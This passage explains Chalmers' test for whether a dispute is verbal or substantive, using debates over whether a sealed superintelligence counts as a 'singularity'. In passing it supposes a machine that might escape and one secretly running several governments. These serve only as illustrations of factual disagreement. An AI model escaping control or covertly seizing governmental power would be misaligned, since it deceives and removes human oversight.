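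Ana and Ben might still disagree about whether the machine will escape. Chalmers would test whether this is part of their dispute by having them imagine the question settled each way. If they agreed that the machine would never escape, Ana would still call it a singularity and Ben still wouldn't, so their disagreement about escape is a separate one. The same is true if they disagree about whether the machine is conscious or whether the public has a right to know about it.

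Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and real between another. Suppose Carla and Dev both think a singularity requires an upheaval, but Carla believes the machine is secretly running several governments and Dev believes it is idle. They disagree about what has happened in the world, and they would still disagree if the word "singularity" were banned. If Carla argued with Eve, who doubts that the machine is intelligent at all, their dispute might be partly about facts and partly about the word.

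The method has an exception for concepts so basic that people have no other words for stating the disagreement. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral term is "good". If its speakers couldn't use that word, they might be unable to express a real moral disagreement. The exception doesn't apply to "singularity", because people can talk about minds, machines, intelligence and changes in human life without using the word.

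Ana and Ben could then argue about how people should use the word "singularity", with Ben appealing to its history and Ana to its usefulness in research. Chalmers doesn't think such a disagreement shows that the original dispute was about more than language, because it concerns the machine only through the word's meaning.

But he also gives cases in which the meaning of a word matters a great deal, such as laws, contracts and terms with strong connotations. If Ana had bet Ben £1,000 in 2035 that the singularity would happen by 2050, they would need to settle what the word meant in their bet, even though they agreed about everything in the room. Connotations could affect many more people. If a company had a superintelligence that did nothing, sealed in its basement, it could truthfully announce, by the existence criterion, that the singularity had happened. Listeners who took the word in Kurzweil's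 sense would expect their lives to change, and might sell their shares or leave their jobs.
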